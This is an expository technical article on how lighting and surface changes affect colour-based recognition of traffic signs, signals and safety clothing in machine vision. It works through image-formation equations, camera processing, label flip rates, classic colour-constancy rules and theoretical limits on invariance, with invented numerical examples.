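# Illumination and reflectance invariance in machine vision used for safety-relevant recognition

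## How light and surface make a pixel, and what invariance means

A recognition system has illumination invariance if it gives an object the same label when only the lighting changes. It has reflectance invariance if the label stays the same when the object's surface changes, through fading, dirt, wetness or a different fabric, provided the object still belongs to the same category. Both properties matter for machines that take safety information from camera images, mainly by recognizing traffic signs, traffic signals, pedestrians, and the fluorescent and reflective clothing that road and rail workers wear.

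Traffic signs convey much of their meaning through colour. Collins (1988), in *Evaluation of Colors for Use on Traffic Control Devices*, lists the meanings in the US highway code: red for stop or prohibition, orange for construction, yellow for general hazards, and green for permitted movement. But a camera only measures the light arriving from the sign, which changes with the hour, the weather and the street lamps. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) note in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* that systems trained in one environment often fail on the same objects at another time of day. People cope better because they have a degree of colour constancy, the ability to judge a surface's colour correctly when the light on it changes.

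Engineers have two broad ways of getting from pixels to a label. They can write a fixed rule by hand, such as a colour threshold, whose form and constants do not come from training, or they can train a network on labelled images. Both methods start from the same pixel values, so this section first explains the physics that produces those values.

### The image equation

For a matt surface, *Designing Color Filters that Make Cameras MoreColorimetric*, a 2020 paper on camera filters, writes the value of one colour channel as

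$$\rho_k = \int_{\omega} E(\lambda)\,S(\lambda)\,Q_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda, \qquad k \in \{R, G, B\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is wavelength, which covers the visible range $\omega$ from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres. $E$ is the illuminant, the strength of the light falling on the scene at each wavelength. $S$ is the reflectance, the share of light at each wavelength that the surface sends back. $Q_k$ is the sensitivity of the sensor in channel $k$. The equation multiplies $E$, $S$ and $Q_k$ at every wavelength and adds up the results.

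If each sensor channel responds only to a narrow band of wavelengths, the sum reduces to one product per channel. *Invariant Descriptors for Intrinsic Reflectance Optimization* (2022) uses this form, $I_c = m \cdot e_c \cdot s_c$, where $e_c$ is the light in channel $c$, $s_c$ is the reflectance, and $m$ is a factor that depends on the angle between the surface and the light.

Different combinations of surface and light can produce the same pixel. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a yellow sign reflects 0.60 of the red light, 0.40 of the green and 0.10 of the blue. Under a white lamp of strength (1, 1, 1), the pixel is (0.60, 0.40, 0.10). Under a reddish lamp of strength (1.0, 0.5, 0.5), it becomes (0.60, 0.20, 0.05). An orange sign with reflectances 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05 produces the same pixel under the white lamp. Nobody can tell the two signs apart from this pixel alone, because it gives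 three readings for six unknowns, the three reflectances and the three lamp strengths. *Color Constancy by Reweighting Image Feature Maps* (2018) accordingly calls recovering the illuminant an ill-posed problem. A working method must also use something else, such as the other pixels, the shape of the sign or an assumption about the light.

The narrow-band form also obscures what happens under low-pressure sodium road lighting, which concentrates its power near 589 nanometres. With only one wavelength present, a surface's reflectance scales all three channels by the same number, $S(589)$. Every ordinary surface therefore gives the same proportions of red, green and blue, and surfaces differ only in brightness.

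Fluorescent dyes are an exception because they absorb light at one wavelength and emit it at a longer one, which the equation above does not allow for. Collins reviews an experiment in which seven observers rarely confused two fluorescent red samples with orange or yellow, even under low-pressure sodium light. However, observers called the fluorescent green samples yellow under the same lamp.

Human colour naming is therefore a poor ground truth. Collins also describes a 1977 experiment by Jerome on the standard US safety colours in very dim light (5.3 lux). Under high-pressure sodium lamps, 69% of observers called the orange sample yellow, and 19% called the red one orange. The correct label has to be the sign's own colour category, regardless of what an observer would call it.

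### Strength, colour and direction of the light

A change in the light's strength multiplies all three channels by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. A change in its colour multiplies them by different factors, as the reddish lamp did. A change in its direction changes $m$, which varies from point to point on a curved or folded surface such as a jacket, so one side darkens while the other brightens.

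Real changes usually mix these. An outdoor shadow is lit by the sky but not directly by the sun, so the shaded part of a sign is dimmer and bluer than the rest. This violates the assumption that one uniform illuminant covers the whole scene, which *The Cube++ Illumination Estimation Dataset* (2020) describes as common in work on colour constancy.

### Matt, glossy and retroreflective surfaces

A matt surface scatters light evenly, and the image equation describes it well. A glossy surface adds a mirror-like reflection on top. The standard description has two terms, which *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) gives as

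$$f_c = m_b \int_{\omega} I(\lambda)\,\rho_c(\lambda)\,S(\lambda)\,d\lambda \;+\; m_s \int_{\omega} I(\lambda)\,\rho_c(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

with $I$ for the illuminant and $\rho_c$ for the sensor sensitivity. The weights $m_b$ and $m_s$ depend on the viewing angle, the direction of the light and the orientation of the surface. The second term contains no reflectance at all, so a highlight takes the colour of the lamp. If the yellow sign above picks up a gloss term of 0.3 under white light, its pixel goes from (0.60, 0.40, 0.10) to (0.90, 0.70, 0.40), a much paler yellow. Rain does this to a surface that was matt when dry.

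Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source. Sign sheeting does this with glass beads or tiny prisms, and the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) measures the effect in candelas per lux per square metre. The returned light is strong only near the line back to the lamp, so at night a sign looks bright to a camera close to the car's own headlights and dull to one far to the side. US rules, as quoted by FHWA, require signs to be retroreflective or illuminated so that they show "the same shape and similar color by both day and night". This comes close to requiring invariance of the material instead of the recogniser.

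In FHWA's *Daytime Color Appearance of Retroreflective Traffic Control Sign Materials* (2013), 17 observers judged four kinds of retroreflective sheeting and one ordinary matt material outdoors by day, in six sign colours. Retroreflection made every colour look less saturated and less bright. The pairs that looked most alike were red with orange and orange with yellow, which is a problem because these colours have different meanings on road signs. As sheeting ages, ultraviolet light, moisture and pollutants reduce the light it returns at night.

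Safety clothing often combines fluorescent fabric for daytime with retroreflective strips for night. The two materials respond to light differently, which matters in track tests of vehicles with pedestrian detection.

### Why a signal lamp differs from a sign

A traffic signal emits its own light, so its pixel value is the lamp's spectrum times the sensor's sensitivity, summed over wavelengths. Apart from some sunlight reflecting off the lens, this value doesn't depend on the illuminant or the reflectance. So correcting for the colour of the scene's light, which helps with a painted sign, can distort a signal's colour.

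Brightness is also a difficulty, because an exposure that suits the road at dusk can be far too long for a lamp. In *Helping driverless cars see red and green and amber*, the Singapore research agency A*STAR describes its system, which takes each picture at both a high and a low exposure. In the bright picture, signs, pedestrians' clothing and the rear lights of other cars can be mistaken for traffic signals. In the dark picture, the background is almost black and the lamps stand out, which is why the method in *Traffic Light and Vehicle Signal Recognition with High Dynamic Range Imaging* looks for candidate lamps there.

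Many LED lamps pulse too fast for the eye to notice, so a camera with a short exposure can capture a signal in its off phase and show it as unlit. Camera makers have only recently had a common standard for measuring image quality in vehicles. That standard, IEEE 2020-2024, appeared in March 2025, according to *IEEE 2020* (2025), a page by Imatest, which sells camera test software.

### From the sensor to the stored image

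The image equation describes a RAW image, the sensor readings before the camera's colour processing, but most classifiers receive processed images. *BurstGP* (2026), a paper on combining bursts of RAW frames, describes a typical processing chain. The camera multiplies the three channels by white-balance gains and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. It then mixes the channels with a colour-correction matrix, raises them to the power 1/2.2 (gamma), and applies a tone curve.

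Exposure, measured in exposure values (EV), scales the readings before they are clipped. A change of $v$ EV multiplies them by $2^{v}$, the convention in *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025). Scaling alone preserves colour because the proportions between the readings stay the same, but clipping can then change those proportions. For example, raising the exposure by 2 EV takes the orange sign from (0.60, 0.20, 0.05) to (2.40, 0.80, 0.20), which clips to (1.00, 0.80, 0.20). Its ratio of red to green falls from 3 to 1.25. The yellow sign's true ratio is 1.5, so the overexposed orange sign now looks yellower than the yellow one.

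Imatest's *Detecting traffic lights with RCCB sensors* (2022) examines a sensor that has red, clear and blue filters and obtains green by subtraction. In one image, the red channel had saturated, which made red and yellow lamps indistinguishable.

White balance is meant to remove the colour of the light. In the simplest version, von Kries correction, the camera divides each channel by the estimated strength of the light in that channel. Dividing (0.60, 0.20, 0.05) by the reddish lamp's (1.0, 0.5, 0.5) gives (0.60, 0.40, 0.10), the yellow sign as it looks under white light. If the camera wrongly estimates the lamp as white, the sign stays orange. The camera normally bases both this estimate and its automatic exposure on the whole frame, so a large white lorry driving into view can change the pixels of a sign even when the light on the sign has not changed.

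The last processing steps make stored values no longer proportional to light. With gamma at 2.2, doubling the light multiplies the stored value by about 1.37. A pure power curve keeps the ratios between a colour's channels constant as brightness changes, but a general tone curve shifts them, even where nothing clips. These steps mostly serve human viewers, and *RAW-Adapter* (2025) points out that many camera operations prioritise the picture's appearance over machine vision.

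### Classifiers, decision boundaries and margins

A classifier computes a score for each category on a list and labels the image with the highest-scoring one. If each possible image is a point in a very large space, the decision boundary is the set of points where the top two scores tie, so a small step across it changes the label. In a fixed rule, an engineer sets the boundary by hand, as in the hue thresholds that *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a driving dataset, still uses to label traffic-light colours. A trained network learns its boundary from the training data, and nobody can simply read it off.

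The margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, prove a simple limit on when a label can flip. Write $\gamma$ for the margin and $\Delta$ for the list of changes in the scores when the image changes. Then a flip requires

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The reasoning is short. For a rival to catch up, the fall in the leading score plus the rise in the rival's score must at least equal the margin, and two such numbers can never add up to more than $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the whole list.

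Suppose "stop sign" scores 5.0 and "no entry" scores 3.8, a margin of 1.2. If a shadow changes these scores by −0.5 and +0.4 and leaves the others unchanged, the right-hand side of the inequality is about 0.9, which is less than the margin, so the label cannot flip. If the changes are −0.7 and +0.7, the right-hand side is 1.4, and the label does flip because "stop sign" now scores 4.3 and "no entry" scores 4.5. The inequality holds for any classifier and any change to the image, but it can only show that a flip is impossible. When the margin is smaller than the right-hand side, the label may or may not flip.

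The effect of a lighting change on the scores has to be measured, because the size of the change in the pixels predicts it poorly. Kalita and Singh brightened images by 10% and fed them to four standard networks, keeping the pretrained weights and training only a new final layer. Averaged over the networks, the brightening changed 2.8% of predicted labels on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), 0.9% and 1.2% on two sets of larger photographs, and 3.7% on retinal scans. Mild JPEG compression changed the CIFAR-10 pixels half as much as the brightening did, yet it changed 21.7% of the predicted labels.

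### The two invariances, exactly

Write $x(E, S)$ for the image of a scene under illuminant $E$ with an object of reflectance $S$, everything else held fixed, and $f$ for the classifier. Illumination invariance over a set of lights $\mathcal{E}$ means

$$f(x(E, S)) = f(x(E', S)) \quad \text{for all } E, E' \in \mathcal{E}$$

Reflectance invariance over a set of surfaces $\mathcal{S}_y$, all of which have the same true category $y$, means

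$$f(x(E, S)) = f(x(E, S')) \quad \text{for all } S, S' \in \mathcal{S}_y$$

($S$ stands for the surface's gloss and retroreflection here too, since wetness and wear change those as well.)

Illumination invariance and reflectance invariance are each defined over a set of lights or surfaces, which the tester has to choose. No classifier is invariant over all lighting conditions, because they include total darkness. The choice of surfaces depends on the task. A pedestrian detector should ignore whether a jacket is orange or grey, but a safety-clothing detector may need to classify jackets by that difference.

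Invariance covers only changes that leave the true category the same. When a signal turns from green to red, the pixels of the lamps change and so does the correct label, so a classifier that kept its old label would be wrong. Testers usually assume that their alterations preserve the true category, though some check. Kalita and Singh checked by showing 360 slightly altered images and 60 unaltered ones to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. It assigned the original category to all 420.

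Invariance is also different from colour constancy. A network that recognises stop signs only by their eight-sided outline does not estimate colour, but it may be very stable under coloured light.

Invariance is separate from accuracy. A classifier that outputs "stop sign" for every image is perfectly invariant but useless. Real models can have a milder form of this problem. On the retinal scans, one of Kalita and Singh's networks (ResNet-50) classified 62% of images correctly, yet on average it kept its label under 93% of the small alterations, which means many of its wrong labels also stayed the same.

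### Label flip rate

The label flip rate is the share of items whose predicted label changes between two lighting or surface conditions:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{A}) \ne f(x_i^{B})\big]$$

where $x_i^{A}$ and $x_i^{B}$ show item $i$ in conditions A and B, and the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. The following invented example has ten signs, each photographed at noon and again under a street lamp.

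| Images | True colour | Label at noon | Label under the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | green | green | green |
| 6 and 7 | yellow | yellow | orange |
| 8 and 9 | orange | yellow | orange |
| 10 | red | orange | brown |

Accuracy is 7 out of 10 both at noon and under the lamp, but five labels changed, a flip rate of 50%. Two correct labels became wrong, two wrong ones became correct, and image 10 went from one wrong label to another. The difference in accuracy can never exceed the flip rate, but it can be zero while the flip rate is large, so comparing accuracy alone can miss the effect of a change in lighting.

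This kind of cancellation does happen. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, tested three models that locate buttons on web pages, before and after a change in the page's visual style. It is a different task and has nothing to do with lighting, but the arithmetic is the same. Over 4,680 paired trials, 378 outcomes went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. About 15% of outcomes changed while accuracy moved by roughly one percentage point. (They counted changes between right and wrong, so a case like image 10 would not show up in their figure.)

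An older measure, flip probability, works on sequences of images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-P, in which each photograph becomes a series of frames that gradually brighten, tilt or blur. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives the flip probability as the share of neighbouring frame pairs with different predicted labels. This is not interchangeable with a comparison of only the first and last frames. If a label changes once over 30 steps of brightening and then stays changed, the flip probability is 1/30, but the first-and-last comparison records a flip.

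### Lost visibility

Visibility is lost when the light removes information a classifier needs to identify an object. If two signs of different categories produce the same image under some light, every classifier has to give them the same label, and at least one label is wrong. Fixing this takes another exposure, another sensor or a different lamp. Invariance fails when the label changes even though the image still contains enough information to identify the object, and better training can fix this.

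Headlight glare is a typical cause of saturation. *Unified Low-Light Traffic Image Enhancement via Multi-Stage Illumination Recovery* (2025) treats glare and reflective surfaces as sources of regions that stay saturated even after software evens out the lighting. Software can fill in these regions plausibly, but where all three channels have reached their maximum, the frame no longer records the surface's colour. Other frames from the same camera may still record it. *Shadow Estimation Method for "The Episolar Constraint"* (2013) used images that one camera took over time and replaced a pixel's saturated values using its colour in the unsaturated images, but did not attempt this for pure white pixels.

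A dark image that looks colourless may still hold usable colour. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, a 2026 paper on RAW denoising, starts from frames so dark that the scene is barely visible. Multiplying the pixel values of one frame by 200 restores the brightness but also brings out heavy noise and a strong false colour. Much of the false colour comes from small errors in the camera's black level, one constant offset per channel, and subtracting estimates of those offsets removes the overall tint. A classifier that fails on such an image may therefore be failing for a fixable reason.

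A recognition system should keep the same label when the lighting changes but the image still contains the information needed to identify the object. If the lighting has destroyed that information, keeping the label can be dangerous. A system that kept reporting "green" for a traffic signal lost in low sun would score perfectly on illumination invariance. It should instead report that it cannot determine the signal's colour, and the vehicle should slow down.

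## What fixed colour rules guarantee, and where their assumptions fail

A fixed colour rule is a formula, so an engineer can work out in advance which lighting changes will alter its label. In an invented example, a red sign has reflectances of 0.60 in red, 0.10 in green and 0.08 in blue, and an orange sign has 0.60, 0.28 and 0.08. The rule labels a sign red if R/G exceeds 3 and orange otherwise, where R and G are the sign's red and green pixel values. Under white light of strength (1, 1, 1), the ratios are 6.0 and 2.14, so the rule labels both signs correctly.

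### Ratio and hue thresholds

With narrow-band sensors, each pixel value is the product of the light, the reflectance and the shading factor $m$, so the ratio is

$$\frac{R}{G} = \frac{m\,e_R\,s_R}{m\,e_G\,s_G} = \frac{e_R}{e_G}\cdot\frac{s_R}{s_G}$$

The factor $m$ and the overall strength of the light both cancel, so the rule guarantees that dimming the lamp or tilting a matt sign can't change the label, as long as no channel clips. But it assumes that the light has roughly equal amounts of red and green. Warm light of strength (1.3, 0.9, 0.5) multiplies both signs' red-to-green ratios by 1.44, giving 8.67 for the red sign and 3.10 for the orange one, so the rule labels the orange sign red.

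By the formula, both labels are right exactly when $e_R/e_G$ is above 0.5 and no higher than 1.4. Raising the threshold from 3 to 3.5 moves this window to between 0.58 and 1.63, which includes the warm light but excludes some greenish light that the lower threshold handled correctly. Whatever the threshold, the window's upper end is 2.8 times its lower end, because the two signs' own ratios differ by that factor.

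The same formula covers fading. Under white light, the rule labels the red sign orange once its green reflectance reaches 0.20. Under the warm light, the limit is 0.29. A sign that has faded to 0.25 has a ratio of 3.47 under the warm lamp and 2.4 at noon, so the rule labels it correctly only under the lamp. With a correction for the colour of the light, the rule would label this sign orange in both cases.

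Gloss defeats the ratio rule too. A white highlight that adds 0.3 to every channel turns the red sign into (0.90, 0.40, 0.38), with a ratio of 2.25. A hue threshold survives this. When red is the largest channel and blue the smallest, the usual formula for hue is

$$H = 60^\circ \times \frac{G - B}{R - B}$$

Hue is calculated from the ratio of two differences between channels, so it stays the same when the same amount is added to every channel or every channel is multiplied by the same number. The red sign has a hue of 2.3° and the orange sign 23.1°, with or without the white highlight. A threshold of 12° classifies both correctly even under the warm light, where their hues are 4.1° and 17.2°. But under a lamp of strength (1.0, 0.5, 0.5), the orange sign's hue falls to 10.7° and it is classified as red. Hue is also unstable near grey, where the denominator of the ratio is tiny. For example,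 the pixel (0.21, 0.20, 0.20) has a hue of 0° and (0.20, 0.21, 0.20) has a hue of 120°.

All of these thresholds are for pixel values proportional to light. After a gamma of 2.2, the red sign's ratio of 6.0 becomes 2.26, so the rule "R/G exceeds 3" will miss the red sign in an ordinary stored image, even in perfect white light. The equivalent threshold for such an image is 1.65.

### Von Kries correction

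With $\hat e_c$ for the estimated light in channel $c$, von Kries correction is

$$I'_c = \frac{I_c}{\hat e_c}$$

Under the warm light, the orange sign's pixel is (0.78, 0.252, 0.04). Dividing by (1.3, 0.9, 0.5) gives back (0.60, 0.28, 0.08). The red-to-green ratio returns to 2.14, and the label is orange again.

With narrow-band sensors and a correct estimate of the light, the correction is exact. With a wrong estimate, the corrected ratio is off by the factor $(e_R/e_G)/(\hat e_R/\hat e_G)$, and the two signs keep their correct labels only while this factor stays between 0.5 and 1.4. The limits that applied to the light itself now apply to the error in estimating it. In their survey *Computational Color Constancy*, Gijsenij, Gevers and van de Weijer (2011) call the channel-by-channel model only an approximation, though a widely accepted one that underpins many other methods.

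The next three rules get the estimate of the light from the picture itself.

### Grey-world, white-patch and grey-edge

The grey-world rule takes the average colour of the image as the colour of the light:

$$\hat e_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} I_c(x)$$

where $x$ runs over the $N$ pixels. It assumes that the surfaces in a scene average to grey, so any tint in the average must come from the lamp.

Suppose the red sign stands in front of brickwork and the whole scene averages (0.50, 0.20, 0.15) under white light. The rule treats this average as the colour of the light. Dividing by it turns the sign into (1.20, 0.50, 0.53), with a red-to-green ratio of 2.4, so the sign is labelled orange when it would have been labelled correctly without the correction.

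Warm light multiplies the sign and the scene average by the same factors, which cancel in the division, so the ratio is still 2.4. Grey-world correction is therefore illumination-invariant in this model, but in front of this wall it gives the wrong result under every lamp. Recognition of the red sign fails whenever the scene's surfaces have an average R/G of 2 or more. Recognition of the orange sign fails when that average is below 0.71, which could happen in front of a hedge.

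Gijsenij and colleagues note this sensitivity to large areas of one colour, and that splitting the image into segments and averaging the segments can help. If the scene consists of the wall, a grey road at (0.20, 0.20, 0.20) and a white van at (0.80, 0.80, 0.80), and each counts once regardless of its size, the average is (0.50, 0.40, 0.38). The red sign's corrected ratio is then 4.8, which is clearly red.

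The white-patch rule uses the maximum instead of the average:

$$\hat e_c = \max_{x} I_c(x)$$

The rule assumes that the brightest point is on a surface that reflects all the light falling on it, and so has the colour of that light. In practice, it takes the maximum of each channel separately, and the three maxima may come from different places. If the frame contains only the red sign and evenly coloured brick, the maxima are (0.60, 0.20, 0.15) and the sign's corrected ratio is 2.0. When the white van enters the frame, all three maxima become 0.80 and the ratio returns to 6.0.

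The estimate depends on a handful of pixels, so one noisy pixel can set it. Smoothing the image first reduces that risk. Clipping is a worse problem. A glint off a chrome bumper under the warm light may saturate all three channels and produce a pixel value of (1, 1, 1). The rule then treats the warm light as white and leaves the image unchanged, so the orange sign keeps its ratio of 3.10.

The two rules belong to one family, which *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* writes as

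$$\left(\int \left|\frac{\partial^n f^{\sigma}(x)}{\partial x^n}\right|^p dx\right)^{1/p} = k\,e$$

Here $f^\sigma$ is the image after smoothing by an amount $\sigma$, $n$ is the order of the derivative, $k$ is a constant and $e$ is the light. With $n = 0$ and $p = 1$, the left side is proportional to the average, which gives grey-world. As $p$ grows, bright pixels count for more, until at $p = \infty$ only the maximum is left, which gives white-patch. Gijsenij and colleagues say that the best $p$ varies between datasets and that users tune it, so these rules are not completely fixed.

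With $n = 1$, the formula uses differences between neighbouring pixels. This is the grey-edge rule from *Edge-Based Color Constancy*, which assumes that the average difference across edges is grey. Large plain surfaces don't affect the estimate because they have no edges. If the sign's border is the only edge in the brick scene, the difference between sign and brick is (0.10, 0.10, 0.07). The estimated light then has equal red and green, so the sign's value stays at 6.0.

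That success depends heavily on the numbers. At night the sign may be the only lit object in a black frame, so the average, the maximum and the edge difference all have the sign's colour. Each of the three rules then divides the sign's colour by itself, which turns the sign grey, with a ratio of 1.0.

### Retinex and log-colour ratios

Retinex is Edwin Land's model of human colour constancy, and it looks quite different at first. The algorithm starts at a random pixel and walks from neighbour to neighbour. At each pixel it records the logarithm of the value there divided by the value at the start of the walk. It does this many times in each channel and averages the records for each pixel. In Brainard and Wandell (1986), in *Analysis of the retinex theory of color vision*, the authors showed that with many long walks the result settles at

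$$\ell_c(x) = \log\frac{I_c(x)}{G_c}$$

where $G_c$ is the geometric mean of all the pixels in channel $c$. This is grey-world correction with a different kind of average. If brick fills the frame evenly, the red sign gets the same 2.4 as before. Another version starts each walk afresh whenever it meets a brighter pixel. Brainard and Wandell showed that, where this calculation settles, it amounts to dividing by the channel's maximum, as in the white-patch rule.

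Brainard and Wandell also simulated what happens when the neighbours change. Each display had nine coloured papers in daylight, and only the bottom three differed between displays. Retinex predicted that one pink paper in the unchanged part would look beige when the bottom row was blue, and purple when the bottom row was yellow. A person sees virtually no change in that paper. When they kept the papers fixed and changed the light, Retinex values stayed roughly constant. They compare using Retinex to using a different reference card for every scene, where a photographer would use one standard grey card.

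Logarithms are also useful without the walks. Taking the logarithm of the ratio rule gives

$$\log\frac{R}{G} = \log\frac{s_R}{s_G} + \log\frac{e_R}{e_G}$$

The shading factor has gone, as before, and the colour of the light is now a constant added to every pixel under the same lamp. In natural logarithms, the red sign is at 1.79, the orange sign at 0.76 and the threshold at 1.10. Warm light adds 0.37 to both signs, which raises the orange sign to 1.13, just above the threshold. The difference between the signs is 1.03 under either light.

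Differences in log colour are therefore invariant to both the strength and the colour of a uniform light. What they give is how much redder one surface is than another. To turn that into a label, the rule needs a surface of known colour in view. A white border on the sign would do, since its own R/G equals $e_R/e_G$, and dividing by it restores 6.0 and 2.14 under any lamp. The assumption has then moved to the border. If algae turn it greenish, with reflectances of 0.35 in red and 0.50 in green, the orange sign's corrected ratio is 3.06 and it is red again. Very dark pixels are a further weakness, since near zero a small sensor error makes a large difference to a logarithm. (Networks can take log colours as input as well.)

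Using logarithms to separate light from surface also depends on narrow-band sensors. A real channel adds up light over many wavelengths, and the logarithm of that sum doesn't split into one term for light and another for surface. Brainard and Wandell make this objection to a related method that takes logarithms and then removes gradual changes across the image.

### Why three channels cannot give perfect constancy

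Maloney and Wandell (1986), in *Color constancy*, worked out how much information a rule would need to avoid all these failures. They described each surface's reflectance curve as a weighted sum of a few fixed curves, and did the same for the light. Recovering a surface's reflectance then means finding its weights.

If an engineer knows the light, they can use a three-channel camera to find three reflectance weights per surface by solving three equations. If the light is unknown, three channels are too few, however many surfaces are in view. Suppose the light also has three weights. Its overall strength can't be separated from the lightness of the surfaces, since doubling the light and halving every reflectance gives identical readings. That leaves two unknowns for the light, so ten surfaces give 30 readings for 32 unknowns, and a hundred give 300 readings for 302.

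Maloney and Wandell solve this by using one more channel than each surface has weights. With three channels and two weights per surface, two different surfaces give six readings for six unknowns. The readings from all surfaces then lie on a plane through the origin of the three-dimensional space of channel values. The plane's tilt depends only on the light, so fitting the plane recovers the light, and solving the equations then recovers the surfaces.

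But most real surfaces need about three weights. Maloney and Wandell cite an analysis of 150 coloured papers from the Munsell collection, a standard set of colour samples, in which three curves captured 99.2% of the variation. Recovering three weights would require a four-channel camera. Gijsenij and colleagues say that methods using such linear models do not give satisfactory results on real-world images.

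So far the difficulty has been the unknown light. Metamers cause trouble even when the engineer knows the light exactly. These are surfaces with different reflectance curves that match under one light. Suppose the green channel responds equally to two narrow bands of wavelengths and averages them. Orange paint A reflects 0.28 in both bands. Orange paint B reflects 0.48 in the first and 0.08 in the second, which also averages 0.28. Under even light the two paints match. Now switch to a lamp with strength 0.5 in the first band and 1.5 in the second. Paint A still gives 0.28, but paint B gives

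$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 \times 0.48 + 1.5 \times 0.08) = 0.18$$

and its R/G is 3.33, which the rule labels red. Von Kries correction can't repair this. A white surface gives 1.0 in the green channel under both lamps, so the correct divisor is 1.0 both times and nothing changes.

To find out how large the problem can be, Logvinenko, Funt and colleagues (*Rethinking Colour Constancy*, 2015) took a flat grey surface under a strongly coloured light and calculated every colour that its metamers could show under neutral light. They then counted how many of the 1,600 Munsell papers fell within that range.

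| Coloured light | Munsell papers within the range, out of 1,600 |
|---|---|
| red | 452 |
| green | 223 |
| blue | 71 |
| yellow | 1 |

Logvinenko and colleagues picked 20 coloured papers from the green case that span the full hue circle. So in principle, 20 surfaces could look the same grey under the green lamp but show 20 different hues under the neutral one. The researchers conclude that colour constancy "simply cannot exist". They also compared von Kries predictions with matches people had made between papers under different lights. The predictions were tolerable for yellow light but poor for the stronger colours, and a few of the predicted colours were ones no physical light can have.

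These calculations allow any reflectance curve between 0 and 1, including curves with abrupt jumps that few real materials have. Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, looked at how often metamers occur among measured surfaces. Sixteen participants had each chosen Munsell papers to match familiar belongings from memory, in rooms lit by plain or filtered daylight. The researchers compared the papers for 17 of these objects with 11,302 measured reflectance spectra. About 5 in 10,000 comparisons produced a metamer under the lights in the experiment, and eight of the objects had none. The participants' colour constancy averaged 93.9% and was no worse for colours with a larger theoretical range of mismatch.

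The impossibility argument still holds, since it only requires that metamers be possible, but Gegenfurtner and colleagues' evidence is the better guide to how often metamers matter by day. It doesn't settle the question for street lighting, because filtered daylight still contains a broad spread of wavelengths, unlike low-pressure sodium light. Authorities specify the sheeting for road signs, so instead of relying on the general argument, engineers can measure the reflectance curves of the red and orange materials and compute their pixel values under each lamp in use.

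### What each invariance discards

A rule can be unaffected by a lighting change only if it discards whatever in the image varies with the lighting, and that may be what distinguishes some categories. The orange sign under a magenta lamp of strength (1.0, 0.357, 1.0) gives the same pixel as the red sign under white light, so any rule that uses only this pixel labels the two alike. If the rule is also invariant across the two lamps, it must give the red and orange signs the same label under both. A designer who wants to tell the signs apart by R/G must therefore accept a narrower range of lights, across which R/G varies by less than a factor of 2.8.

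| What the rule ignores | Two things it can then no longer tell apart |
|---|---|
| Brightness (ratio and hue thresholds) | The orange sign, and a brown one at (0.30, 0.14, 0.04) |
| An added white highlight (hue thresholds) | The red sign, and a matt pink one at (0.90, 0.40, 0.38) |
| The average colour of the scene (grey-world) | A frame filled with red, and a frame filled with orange |
| Anything that neighbouring pixels share (log-colour differences) | Red (6.0) beside orange (2.14), and orange (2.14) beside pale green (0.77) |

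The first row matters in the United States, where orange signs mark roadworks and brown ones mark recreational sites. The last row gives R/G ratios in brackets, and in both pairs the first ratio is 2.8 times the second.

Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, in *In Search of Illumination Invariants*, proved an extreme version of this trade-off, for brightness images of matt objects under a single distant lamp. Take any two images $I$ and $J$, even of completely different things. Let $a$ and $b$ be vectors giving the direction and strength of two lamps, $n$ the direction that the surface faces at a given point, and $\alpha$ its reflectance there. For one object to produce both images, it must satisfy

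$$I = \alpha\, a \cdot n, \qquad J = \alpha\, b \cdot n$$

at every point. Eliminating $\alpha$ leaves an equation for the shape alone,

$$(I\,b - J\,a)\cdot n = 0$$

Chen and colleagues show that for almost any pair of lamps, this equation has a smooth solution with no shadows. Either of the first two equations then gives the reflectance. So some object, with the right relief and paint pattern, would look like $I$ under one lamp and like $J$ under the other. A function that never changes with the lighting must therefore have the same value for $I$ and $J$. Since $I$ and $J$ could be any two images, the function has the same value for all images and can't distinguish any objects.

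The proof works only if any object can be chosen. Road signs, however, are flat and come from a short list, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had found lighting invariants for flat objects. For other objects, they suggest using a measure that changes little with lighting instead of a true invariant. Using more than 20 million samples from 1,280 images of 20 objects, they found that the direction in which brightness changes across an image is fairly insensitive to the lamp's position.

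### Calculating a rule's failures and searching for a network's

The ratio rule labels a red sign correctly exactly when $s_R e_R > 3\,s_G e_G$. Given a catalogue of lamps and a fading curve for the sign, an engineer can list every combination of lamp and fading that makes the rule fail before installing a camera. With grey-world correction, the inequality also depends on the surroundings, but the engineer can still calculate whether it holds.

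With a trained network, testers have to search for lights under which it fails, or try to prove a bound on how far its output can move. Failures can turn up in places where the task gives no reason to expect them. The *Boosting Illuminant Estimation* researchers tested six networks that estimate the colour of the light, which shouldn't depend on how bright the scene is. They rendered 20 scenes, each under five light colours and with a lamp in eight positions, then trained the networks on half of the positions and tested them on the other half. Only the brightness pattern differed between the two halves. The networks' average errors were 0.12° to 0.79° on the training images and 0.81° to 2.96° on the test images, increases of between 275% and 725%. (The error is the angle between the estimated and true light colours, treated as directions in RGB space.)

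The errors are less serious than the percentages suggest. Networks usually do better on the images they trained on, and even an error of 2.96° is modest. Still, a uniform change in brightness provably can't alter the colour that a grey-world rule estimates, and one can calculate the shift caused by moving a lamp. The researchers had to render 800 images to find out how such changes affect the networks.

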